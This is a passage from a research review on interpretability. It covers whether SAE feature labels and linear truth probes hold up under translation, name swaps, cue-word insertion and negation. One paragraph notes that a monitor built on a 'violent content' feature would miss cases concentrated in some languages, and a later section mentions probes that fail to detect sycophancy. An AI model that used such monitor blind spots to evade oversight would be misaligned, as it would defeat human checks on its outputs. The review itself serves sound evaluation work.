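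The SAE's own training data may also matter. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) notes that most SAEs are trained only on English text. The paper compares matching SAEs for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, trained on either English or multilingual Wikipedia. The multilingual SAEs were better at making Gemma write in a chosen language without degrading the text, and the gains for Llama were smaller. The study didn't measure miss rates, but its results make it plausible that some features fail in Serbian because the SAE captures the model's activations poorly, even if the model represents the meaning well.

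To separate these explanations, someone could train two otherwise identical models on Serbian text, one mostly in Latin script and the other mostly in Cyrillic. If scarcity is the cause, the rarer script should be at a disadvantage in each model. Training SAEs on the same two mixes while keeping the model fixed would show how much of the disadvantage comes from the SAEs.

### Real features, unreliable labels

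Karne interprets the features as real "but their labels overpromise", and the evidence supports both claims. Features that fire on two-thirds of the Serbian Cyrillic translations and almost none of the unrelated sentences clearly respond to something in the content. But someone reading the label "diseases and conditions" would have no reason to expect that changing the alphabet could turn the feature off.

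How much this matters depends on the use. A label that is less accurate in Serbian is acceptable to someone who wants to know roughly what a feature does. The inaccuracy becomes unacceptable when someone uses a "violent content" feature to monitor a chatbot, because the failures would be concentrated among users of particular languages, and a test in English would never reveal them. A monitor that combines many features would be less vulnerable, particularly if a related feature fires when the expected one doesn't.

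Karne suggests that labeling pipelines could take their top examples from several languages, or flag features that respond inconsistently to translations, but hasn't tested either idea. Using examples from several languages would give the labeling model better evidence of what the feature responds to. It wouldn't make the feature fire more often in Serbian, so a monitor would still need the flags. Anyone relying on a content label can already translate a few dozen sentences into the languages they need and count how often the feature fails to fire.

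## Does a feature follow the concept, or particular names and cue words?

Features for people's names mostly behave as their labels predict when someone swaps one name for another. Features labeled "reasoning" fit their label much less well, because many of them respond to phrases like "Let's break down" even when no reasoning follows. Most tests in this section, unlike rewording and translation, either keep nearly all the words and replace the one that matters, or add words that usually accompany a concept to a text that lacks it.

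### Features for single names

Changing "Tom gave Mary a drink" to "Tom gave Anna a drink" should turn off a feature for Mary but not a feature for giving. Mei and Ma also swapped single words, but they had no labels, so they couldn't check whether the right features had turned off.

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) tests features for particular names in GPT-2 small. The prompts look like "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". If the second "Tom" becomes "Mary", the right answer becomes "Tom". After this change, a feature that only detects the name "Mary" should stay on, because the name now appears twice, while a feature for Mary as the recipient should turn off.

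Munigety trained an SAE with 1,024 features on the activations at the last token of 2,000 such prompts. For each of the 16 names in the prompts, at least one feature had a mean activation of 30 to 52 when that name was the recipient and 0 to 7 when it was the giver. These features therefore depend on both the name and the person's role in the sentence.

The features also slightly influence the answer. Before choosing a word, the model gives each candidate a raw score, called a logit, and the right name's logit was normally about 3.7 higher than the wrong one's. Removing a feature cut this lead by about 0.7 when the feature's own name was the right answer, and hardly changed it otherwise. When Munigety removed 15 of the features at once, the model still preferred the right name on 98 percent of the prompts, so other parts of the network must carry the same information.

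Munigety then repeated the tests with new places and objects, and with a new sentence frame: "After Mary and Tom arrived at the store, it was Tom who handed a drink to". For comparison, Munigety also tested one of the model's attention heads, the units that carry out attention. This test runs the model on two prompts with different names, copies the head's output from one run into the other, and measures how much of the difference between the two answers this restores.

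| Prompts | Share of the difference that one head restores | Activation of the name features | Loss of lead after removing one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.02 | 28 to 52 | 0.89 |
| New places and objects | 1.07 | not given | 0.79 |
| New sentence frame | 0.96 | 27 to 44 | 0.42 |

The head does the same job in all three conditions. The name features also keep firing in the new frame, but removing them has only about half the effect. Munigety concludes that a feature can remain a good detector after the wording changes but lose much of its influence on the output.

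The size of this loss is uncertain. The effect of the feature for "Sid" fell from 0.85 in the original frame to 0.08 in the new one, but in another test in the same paper, its effect in the original frame was only 0.34. The ten features averaged about 0.65 in that test, rather than 0.89. Relative to 0.65, the new frame reduced their average effect by about a third.

The last change used eight names that the SAE had never seen. None of the ten best name features was the strongest for any of them, which is consistent with the labels, since a "Carol" feature should not fire for Anna. However, the features that responded were less specific. Feature 103 was the strongest for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate, feature 179 for Lucy and Emma, and feature 181 for Peter and Paul. The pattern of one feature per name seems to depend on the names in the SAE's training data.

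### Changing one fact about a city

Swapping "Paris" for "Tokyo" changes the country, the language and the continent all at once, so a feature that responds to the swap could stand for any of them. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, found a way to separate these attributes by making the swap inside the model. (Jing Huang also led the earlier study of neurons in GPT-2 XL.) To test a supposed "continent" feature, they do the following:

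1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the feature's value.
2. Run it on "Paris is in the continent of", but set the feature to the recorded value. If the label is right, the model should answer "Asia".
3. Set the feature to the same value while the model processes "People in Paris speak". The model should still answer "French".

They combine the results into a single score:

cause = share of answers about the chosen attribute that change to the second city's value

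isolation = share of answers about the other attributes that stay the same

score = (cause + isolation) ÷ 2

The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. A "feature" here can be several directions or SAE features together. The table gives scores in percent for some of the methods that Huang and colleagues tried on Llama 2 7B, first on entities held out from training and then on held-out prompts.

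| What the method changes | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation at the name's last token | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Directions from a probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Directions trained to change the chosen attribute | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Directions trained to change it and leave the others alone | 60.1 | 65.6 |

An intervention that did nothing would score about 0 for cause and 100 for isolation, or roughly 50 overall, so the SAE features did slightly worse than no change. This is partly because the SAE can't reproduce the original activation exactly, and its errors enter the model along with the change. The SAE was also small by current standards, with 16,384 features and training data of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each type of entity, so the result is a poor guide to newer SAEs. The best method had an advantage because it was trained on the same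 kind of intervention that the benchmark measures.

Some attributes were hard to separate with any method. Changing the directions for a city's country also changed its language, and changing those for latitude also changed longitude, while language and continent were easier to separate. All five methods trained on labeled answers or interventions had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests that the model doesn't represent these attributes fully separately. If so, a feature labeled "country" that also affects language may be as close to "country" as anything in that model. Huang and colleagues treat such failures as information about how the model organizes its knowledge, and don't assume that a perfect feature exists.

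### Names the model knows

A feature can also represent something that many names have in common. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that indicate whether a model knows the person or thing a name refers to. They asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about roughly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They left out the cases in between. For each SAE feature, they then calculated

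separation = share of known names on which it fires − share of unknown names on which it fires

They did this separately for players, films, cities and songs, and chose the feature whose lowest score across the four was highest, so a feature that recognized only famous athletes would not qualify. They reversed the subtraction to get a feature for unknown names.

In Gemma 2 2B, the "known" feature fires on "Michael Jordan", the film "12 Angry Men" and the song "Yellow Submarine". The "unknown" feature fires instead on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". These examples are hand-picked, but the researchers also tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" features fired more often on these titles and the "known" features less often, as expected if the labels are right.

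Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the basic test on 800 names that had not been used to choose the features. The "known" feature had an AUROC of 0.874 and the "unknown" feature 0.745, so the features distinguish the two groups, but with many errors.

The "known" feature may respond to a familiar spelling rather than to the thing the name refers to. A reader would probably take "Michael Joordan" for a misspelling of the same man's name. Che and Li tested this with 500 pairs of names for the same thing, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and its abbreviation "BFP4F". Common names activated the feature more strongly than rare ones, so it doesn't simply follow the entity. But the model's answers were also 11.2 percentage points more accurate with the common name. "The model recognizes this name" is therefore a better label than "the model knows this entity".

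But the feature doesn't seem to cause the better answers. When Che and Li copied its value from the common name into the prompt with the rare name, accuracy fell by 0.2 points. Copying the model's whole activation at the same place raised accuracy by 10.6 points, nearly the full difference. Most of the information in that activation that helps the model answer is therefore outside this feature.

Ferrando and colleagues had offered a different kind of evidence that the model uses these features. They steered the model by adding a feature's direction to its activations as it ran. Adding the "unknown" direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. In Che and Li's replication, the same steering raised the share of such refusals from 33 to 79 percent.

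This steering pushes the feature far beyond any value it takes on ordinary text. When Che and Li set it to a value near the top of its normal range, only at the last token of the name, refusals rose by 1.5 points, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to 4.2. Setting it to the extreme value at that token raised refusals by 12 points. The labels describe reasonably well when the two features fire, but the steering result is weak evidence that the model's refusals normally depend on those features.

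### Candidates for a "reasoning" feature

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers have looked for the features that represent it. The usual method is to compare texts with and without reasoning and pick the features whose activations differ most. But the texts also differ in wording. Written-out reasoning is full of words like "wait", "but" and "let", so a feature that detected only "wait" could look like a reasoning feature.

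Ma and colleagues therefore treat features found in this way as candidates and test them against their three criteria in turn. A feature must activate much more strongly on reasoning than on other text, must not activate on stock phrases alone, and must activate similarly when the text is paraphrased.

The main experiments use three layers each of Google's Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-4B, and one layer of an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. The reasoning texts come from two collections, one of hard mathematics problems and one of questions about many subjects. Pairing each of the seven layers with each collection gives 14 configurations. For each, the researchers took 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 ordinary ones, mainly from the web, and cut them to 64 tokens. They recorded each feature's highest activation in each text and kept the 100 features with the largest Cohen's d. The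 average d of these candidates ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, a medium to large difference.

If the candidate features responded to reasoning in general, both collections should have produced much the same list. In the Gemma models, only 11 to 32 of the 100 features were on both lists, which counts against the label "reasoning".

### Inserting a few words

For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which it fired most strongly. They then inserted three of these tokens into ordinary text, at the beginning, at scattered places, or in place of other words. They also tried sequences of two or three tokens, and tokens together with the words that usually came before them. A true reasoning feature should hardly activate, because three tokens in a text of 64 don't add any reasoning.

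The researchers compared 500 texts with insertions to 500 without, and classified each feature by which of eight ways of inserting tokens had the strongest effect. The last column of the table pools their counts for all 14 configurations. This gives 1,400 candidates, some of which appear under both collections.

| Class | Cohen's d after insertion | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 44% |
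| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not statistically significant | 26% |

Depending on the configuration, 45 to 90 percent of the candidates fell into one of the first three classes. Counting only the best of eight attempts makes a chance result more likely, but with 500 texts in each group, even an effect of 0.2 would rarely arise by chance.

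The weakest class counts less against the label than the others do. A feature that represents reasoning might reasonably respond a little to "therefore", because that word often signals that reasoning will follow. Without the weakest class, the share is still a majority, at 56 percent.

A large d also doesn't mean that three words have the same effect as real reasoning. For one configuration, layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B with the mathematics problems, Ma and colleagues give the activations themselves:

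| Text | Mean across features | Median across features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 416.5 | 26.2 |
| Ordinary with inserted tokens | 549.8 | 68.5 |
| Reasoning | 558.3 | 144.2 |

Inserting the tokens raises the mean activation almost to its level on real reasoning, but a few features with very high activations dominate that mean. The median rises only about a third of the way, so the typical candidate feature in this configuration responds to more than its top tokens. This configuration also had the fewest token-driven features, and the remaining gap may be smaller in others.

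The results also vary by model. In Gemma 2 2B, an older model tested separately, only 1 or 2 percent of the candidates were fully token-driven, though 43 to 56 percent showed at least a weak effect. Choosing the candidates by a statistic other than Cohen's d made little difference. In layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B, 95 and 96 percent of the features chosen by two alternative statistics responded to inserted tokens.

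### Counterexamples written by a language model

The context-dependent features might still have been genuine reasoning features, so Ma and colleagues examined up to 20 from each configuration, 248 in all. They showed Google's Gemini 3 Pro the tokens and texts that activated a feature most and asked it to guess what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote two kinds of text to test the guess. The first kind contained the suspected pattern but no reasoning, and was expected to activate the feature. The second kind paraphrased the reasoning texts that had activated the feature most, keeping the reasoning but avoiding the pattern, and was expected not to activate it. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and the search stopped once three of each kind had produced the expected result.

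Feature 1123 in Gemma-3-4B had fired on a solution to a problem in which Jane has 7 stickers and gives 4 away. It also fired on a text about stocking an office break room with coffee, which began "To support the developers effectively, I first comprehensively stocked". It did not fire on a version of the sticker solution that kept the subtraction but left out "I" and "initially". Gemini concluded that the feature detects a style of first-person narration with words like "first", "next" and "effectively". Another feature, 13118, had fired on a multiplication broken into steps, and it also fired on instructions for wrapping plates separately before a move.

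None of the 248 features met the criteria. Gemini, which also made the final classification, rejected 236 of them with high confidence. The researchers examined another 126 cases with other models or other ways of choosing candidates, and none of those passed either.

This is a much harsher test than measuring how often a feature misses ordinary paraphrases. Gemini could write up to 50 texts of each kind, and three successes were enough, so a feature that was right most of the time could still fail. But in three quarters of the 153 cases for which the paper reports the number of rounds, the feature failed within two. At least three in ten of Gemini's texts must have worked in those cases, which is a high error rate even for texts designed to cause errors.

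Some of the false alarms are debatable. Someone who explains which plates to wrap first, and why, is arguably planning, and planning is close to reasoning. Running the same search on features with uncontroversial labels, such as the one for Arabic script, would also help. If Gemini could find counterexamples to those labels just as easily, the result would reflect the difficulty of the test more than anything specific to reasoning.

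Ma and colleagues also amplified three of the top candidates while Gemma-3-12B answered difficult mathematics and science questions. Accuracy fell in five of the six comparisons and stayed the same in the other. They give this result little weight because amplifying a feature for "wait" might make a model write "wait" more often, and so change how it approaches a problem, even if the feature represents only the word.

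### Why sparsity could favor a cue

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might end up with features for cue words. They assume that the activation on a piece of reasoning has two parts:

h = a·v₁ + b·g

The first part is a cue, such as "wait", which always points in the same direction v₁ and has strength a. The second part is the content of the reasoning, which differs from text to text. It has overall strength b and spreads at random over k − 1 other directions, at right angles to one another and to v₁.

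The SAE represents h as a list of strengths z, one for each direction. It minimizes the usual training objective, with λ as the weight of the penalty on the strengths. The researchers give the SAE a perfect dictionary that already contains all k directions, so any loss must come from the penalty. Because the directions are at right angles, the best strength for each is the true strength moved toward zero by λ/2, or exactly zero if the true strength was smaller than λ/2.

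The cue loses only λ/2, so a strong cue survives. The content has to divide its strength among k − 1 directions, which leaves each with a typical strength of b/√(k − 1). As k grows, most of these fall below λ/2 and vanish. The theorem puts a limit on the sum of the squared content strengths that remain, on average:

E[z₂² + … + zₖ²] ≤ b² · √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) ÷ u, where u = λ√(k − 1) ÷ (2b)

Here u is the cutoff λ/2 divided by the typical strength in one direction. Because u² appears in the exponent, the surviving content shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows.

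For an invented example, let the cue and the content be equally strong, with a = b = 1, and let λ be 0.5, so that the cutoff is 0.25. The cue keeps a strength of 0.75, or 56 percent of its original square, however many directions the content has. The shares for the content follow from the exact expression that the researchers derive on the way to the theorem:

| Directions in the content | Typical strength in each | Share of the squared strength that survives |
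|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 42% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 8.5% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.2% |

With 100 directions, the SAE keeps most of the cue and almost none of the content, though both were equally strong initially. The researchers prove a similar result for TopK SAEs. If such an SAE keeps 10 features and the content spreads over 10,000 directions, the SAE captures at most about 2 percent of the content on average.

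The argument depends heavily on assuming that the content is random. If all reasoning shared a component that pointed in a fixed direction, the SAE would keep that direction for the same reason that it keeps "wait". The theorem therefore can't show that SAEs lack reasoning features, because it assumes that the cue is the only stable part. Ma and colleagues describe their model as simplified and use it to motivate their experiments. The model does explain how a feature could separate two sets of texts very well and still miss most of what distinguishes them.

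### Reasoning without the cue words

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features that stood out in a comparison of two sets of texts. They call their definition of a reasoning feature intentionally strict. A feature that responds partly to a cue and partly to reasoning would fail it, despite carrying some information about reasoning. The model might also spread its reasoning over many features, or represent it in a way that no sum of directions captures. The model may therefore represent reasoning in a form that this test can't detect, but the label "reasoning" would still be wrong for a single feature that fires on a text about coffee.

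Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, suspected that training SAEs on single tokens caused the problem. Representing the word "wait" helps an SAE reconstruct the activation at that word. They instead averaged the activations over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens and trained an SAE to reconstruct the average. For comparison, they trained two SAEs of the same size on single tokens, using the same text and the same model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B.

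Researchers tested whether the SAEs could detect backtracking, where a writer gives up one approach and tries another. Backtracking usually comes with cue words such as "wait," but a passage can backtrack without them ("The route is blocked; let's return and try another") or contain one without backtracking ("Please wait by the entrance"). After the researchers removed the cue words from passages with backtracking, the SAE trained on averages still detected 66 percent of the passages. The two SAEs trained on single tokens each detected less than 5 percent.

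This is likely because one "wait" makes up only a small part of the average over a long passage, whereas the change of plan affects many of its tokens. In the theorem's terms, averaging reduces the strength of the cue, a, relative to that of the content. The new SAE also had more features for broad concepts. In a random sample of 1,000 of its features, 34.8 percent responded to a consistent meaning or function that no simple rule about wording could explain, compared with 17.2 percent for one of the token-level SAEs.

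These results suggest that the model represents at least one kind of reasoning separately from its cue words, and that finding this representation depends partly on the SAE's design. The new SAE still missed a third of the passages without cues. Ma and colleagues' search would be a harder test, because Gemini tailors the counterexamples to each feature.

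## Does a truth direction reverse when a sentence is negated?

A truth direction often fails to reverse if it comes from a probe trained only on affirmative sentences. Adding negated sentences to the training data usually helps, though in the middle layers of some recent models, even a probe trained only on affirmative sentences handles simple negations well.

A truth direction is a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones. A truth probe's score should change sign when a sentence is negated. A probe that ignored "not" would score "The city of Paris is not in France" about as high as "The city of Paris is in France", and so wrongly count the negated sentence as true.

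The usual test is to train a probe on affirmative statements and calculate its AUROC on negated ones. AUROC is the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. An AUROC of 1 means the scores reversed as they should. An AUROC near 0 means the probe ranks false negations above true ones, as it would if "not" had no effect on its scores. Papers often call this result inverted, which is confusing because the scores failed to reverse.

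### The first truth probes

The dispute began in 2023 with models that are now long out of date. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argued that a model needs some record of whether a sentence is true in order to predict what comes next. For example, a text that says "The sun orbits the Earth" is more likely to go on to call this a misconception. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, showed in a one-layer toy model that the need to predict text can be enough to produce such a record. The model learned to separate true statements from false ones when statements of each kind tended to appear together.

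Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They made most of the false ones by taking a value from the wrong row of a table, changing "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" to "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34", for example. They ran the statements through two models from Meta, OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B, and trained a small neural network to classify the activations from a single layer. To check that the network hadn't just learned about one subject, they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

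The probe's average accuracy was between 71 and 83 percent, depending on the model. OPT was only 54 percent accurate when given a few labeled examples and asked directly, so the probe extracted information that direct questioning did not.

But holding out a topic changes only what the statements are about. Few of the statements contained a negation, so in every topic the true ones mostly paired things that belong together, such as hydrogen and the atomic number 1, and the false ones paired things that don't. A probe that measured only whether the things in a sentence belong together could pass this test.

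### Adding "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probes on LLaMA 30B, a larger model with 60 layers, and tested them on negations of the same statements. "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". For each layer, they kept the best of ten probes. The table gives the accuracy for scientific facts, in percent:

| Layer | Original facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after adding negations to the training data |
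|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81 | 37 | 60 |
| 56 | 82 | 37 | 57 |
| Last | 83 | 41 | 53 |

If adding "not" had never changed the probes' answers, their accuracy on the negated facts would have been about 17 to 19 percent, because every right answer would have become wrong and vice versa. Their actual accuracy was higher, so they must have changed some answers. Assuming they changed right and wrong answers equally often, they changed roughly a third of them. Results were similar for statements about companies, where accuracy fell from 72–77 percent on the originals to 43–56 percent on their negations.

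For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann trained new probes on all the affirmative statements, including the facts whose negations were in the test, plus 550 labeled negations about companies. Accuracy improved but was still far lower than on the original facts. They concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in sentences that differ even slightly.

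The first test supports this conclusion well. The second is weaker evidence than it looks, because the training data also contained about 16,000 other statements. Negations made up only about 3 percent of the data, so a probe could classify nearly all its training examples correctly even if it misclassified the negations. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more negated examples would probably produce better probes, but doubt that this would solve the general problem.

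### Truth or close association?

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for the feature that the earlier probes might have found. They used Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and wrote simpler statements from fixed templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]".

A probe might track the probability of the text instead of its truth. Among affirmative statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that the 70B model assigned to the statement. Among the negated versions the correlation was −0.63, because the model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in". For statements about the meanings of Spanish words, the correlation was 0.95 for affirmative statements and −0.89 for negated ones. A probe that tracked probability would therefore do well on affirmative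 statements and badly on negated ones. A probe might also track close association, such as that between Beijing and China, which is the same whether or not the sentence contains "not".

Marks and Tegmark plotted the 13B model's activations for statements about cities and for their negations. In early layers, the direction from false to true statements in one set was opposite to that in the other. The two directions were at right angles in the layers that followed, and they lined up in later layers. These results suggest that the model represents both truth and something like association.

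If association misleads a probe, training on both statements and their negations should help, because association then matches truth in half the examples and opposes it in the other half. Adding the negated city statements improved accuracy on other datasets, mostly on negated statements about Spanish words. Adding "x is smaller than y" statements to a training set of "x is larger than y" statements also helped, although neither kind contains "not" and most of the test statements had a very different structure. This is better evidence that training on opposites cancels a misleading feature, because the probe can't have just learned how to treat the word "not".

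Marks and Tegmark also intervened in the models. They gave each model two statements about Spanish words, each labeled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third for it to label. When the third statement was false, they added a truth direction to its activations and measured how far the model moved toward answering TRUE. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model became as confident as it was about real true statements. The table gives the results for directions that run from the average false statement to the average true one:

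| Statements used to find the direction | Effect in 13B | Effect in 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text with no facts in it | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The directions clearly affect the model's answers, but a direction for likely text (last row) worked about as well as several of the truth directions. All the statements in this test were affirmative ones about Spanish words, where truth and probability nearly coincide, so moving an activation toward "likely" could have much the same effect as moving it toward "true". The difference was clearer in the reverse experiment, which tried to make true statements look false. The direction from city statements had effects of 0.90 and 0.89, compared with 0.54 and 0.27 for the likely-text direction.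 Repeating the intervention on negated statements would have been a stricter test.

The two measures of quality also conflicted. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probe for the 13B model more accurate on the same Spanish statements, but reduced the effect of intervening from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for this.

### Two directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failures with two directions, which they found in models from the Llama and Gemma families. Along the general truth direction, t_G, true statements lie on the same side whether they are affirmative or negated. Along the other, t_P, true statements lie on one side when affirmative and on the opposite side when negated, and false statements do the reverse.

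Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Leaving out everything else in the activation,

activation = τ · t_G + τ · p · t_P

The product τ · p is +1 for both "Paris is in France" (true and affirmative) and "Paris is not in France" (false and negated). It is −1 for both sentences about Paris and Japan. So t_P shows whether the claim would be true without the word "not". For these sentences, that is the same as Marks and Tegmark's close association.

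For an invented example in two dimensions, let t_G be (1, 0) and t_P be (0, 2). The average true affirmative statement is then at (1, 2) and the average false one at (−1, −2), so a probe trained on affirmative statements finds the direction (1, 2). For negated statements, the same calculation gives (1, −2). Adding the two directions cancels t_P and leaves (2, 0), which points the same way as t_G. The last two columns show the scores of a probe trained only on affirmative statements, with direction (1, 2), and of one trained equally on both kinds, with direction (1, 0):

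| Statement | Activation | Affirmative-only probe | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The affirmative-only probe gets both affirmative statements right and both negated ones wrong. Adding "not" to "Paris is in France" lowers its score from 5 to 3, when it should have become negative. The other probe gets all four right, although its scores are closer to zero.

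If G and P are the lengths of t_G and t_P, the affirmative-only probe gives a true negated statement a score of

G² − P²

which is 1 − 4 = −3 here. If t_P were only (0, 0.5), the score would be 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the same kind of probe would handle negation correctly. The result therefore depends on which direction is stronger. This also explains the plots from the 13B model. The directions for affirmative and negated statements point in roughly opposite ways when t_P is much stronger, are at right angles when the two are equal, and line up when t_G is much stronger.

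Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found the first of these patterns in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. A direction from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. Combining it with a direction from negated statements raised the AUROC on negated statements to 0.954. The cosine similarity between the two directions was −0.415, compared with −0.6 in the invented example. A value of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite.

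Researchers can always calculate a t_G and a t_P, because any two directions, one for affirmative and one for negated statements, have a sum and a difference. The formula itself is therefore not much of a discovery. The evidence for a general truth direction is that t_G separates true from false statements on topics that the researchers did not use to find it. t_G could still be a mixture of several features that agree on simple statements but would disagree on others.

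### More capable models

The explanation leaves open why t_P is stronger in some cases than in others. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute the failures to the models rather than to the probes. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics, such as animals, cities and Spanish words, and tested them on the negations of the same statements. They did this for eight models from Meta:

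| Model, in its base and chat or instruction-tuned versions | Topics on which the probes succeeded |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 (base), 6 of 6 (instruction-tuned) |

The four kinds of probe gave nearly the same results on most of the models, which suggests that the choice of probe matters less than the model.

However, Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. A probe with an AUROC of 0.55 on negated statements would pass, though it would barely separate true statements from false ones. The table is therefore better evidence about how often t_G is stronger than t_P than about how well the probes work.

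They also tested whether the probes create the truth direction themselves, by replacing the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers and training new probes on statements about animals. The AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the real model. The probes therefore depend on something the model learned in training, but that may not be truth, because the test used affirmative statements, which a probe could classify just as well by association.

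A further limitation is that Bao and colleagues read each model at a single layer, the one where true and false statements differed most relative to the variation within each group. For Llama 3.1 8B, this was layer 12 of 32 in the base version and layer 13 in the instruction-tuned version. Later work suggests that a slightly deeper layer might have produced a different result.

### From early to middle layers

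In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at every layer of their main model, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. The simplest statements had the form "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onward, the probes separated true from false affirmative statements almost perfectly. But between layers 4 and 10, they had an AUROC of about 0 on negated statements. Probes in the middle layers worked well on both.

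To find out why, Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along each of Bürger's two directions. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38 percent and t_G for about 10 percent. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had analyzed, each accounted for about 33 percent. By the middle layers, t_G dominated and t_P's share was shrinking.

These shares behave roughly like P² and G² in the formula above, and they predict the same pattern of failure, then chance, then success. They also suggest another possible reason why Bao and colleagues' probe passed on four of six topics in this model. If the two directions are about equally strong near layer 12, small differences between topics could determine which ones pass. A probe a few layers deeper might have passed on all six.

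Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing. This fits the plots from the older 13B model, which went through the same stages. Plausibly, the model's early layers look up whether Paris belongs with France, and slightly later layers combine the answer with "not".

They also say that the early probes mainly capture sentence polarity, which is misleading. A probe that only detected "not" would score all affirmative statements about the same, and likewise all negated statements, so its AUROC would be about 0.5 within each group. A probe that gets almost everything right in one group and almost everything wrong in the other must be sensitive to whether the claim without "not" is true.

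The choice of layer can't explain every failure. Levinstein and Herrmann read activations from the last nine layers of LLaMA 30B, where t_P should have faded if that model worked like Llama 3.1. Vicidomini found the failure at layer 14 of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Less capable models may make the transition later or less completely, which would reconcile these results with those of Bao and colleagues. But nobody in this dispute has compared many models layer by layer. Poulis and colleagues tested only four, with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

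### Instructions, premises and other kinds of truth

Even in the later layers, a probe that handles negation can fail when the input changes in another way. Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement. For simple facts, the truth directions with and without this question were almost at right angles, and probes trained on the bare statements did much worse at some layers when the question was added. The question doesn't change whether Paris is in France, so it shouldn't have affected a truth probe.

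Probes also failed on harder statements. A probe trained on claims about two cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", had an AUROC of only 0.57 on similar claims about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city claims reached 0.82, so the activations contained some information about whether these claims were true, but in a different direction.

Negation can also appear in the text before a statement. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) tests statements that follow an affirmed or negated premise. A statement's position along the truth direction changed with the premise, as it should if the premise is relevant to the statement, but irrelevant text changed it too.

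*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that truth directions range from general ones, which work for many kinds of truth, to specific ones. Probes trained on factual statements failed to detect sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and probes trained on sycophancy failed on factual statements. Training on all the kinds together still produced a direction that worked across them. This resembles the negation results, where a probe trained on only affirmative or only negated statements learned too narrow a direction and a probe trained on both did better.

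No single direction may be able to meet the strictest prediction, that negating a sentence changes the sign of its score but not the size. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compares separately trained directions for "is true" and "is false", averaging the results over 16 models. If the two directions were opposites, their cosine similarity would be close to −1. It was higher than that for every kind of probe, and highest for the kind that generalized better. A statement's score for "is true" can therefore fall without its score for "is false" rising by the same amount.

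### Intervening on polarity

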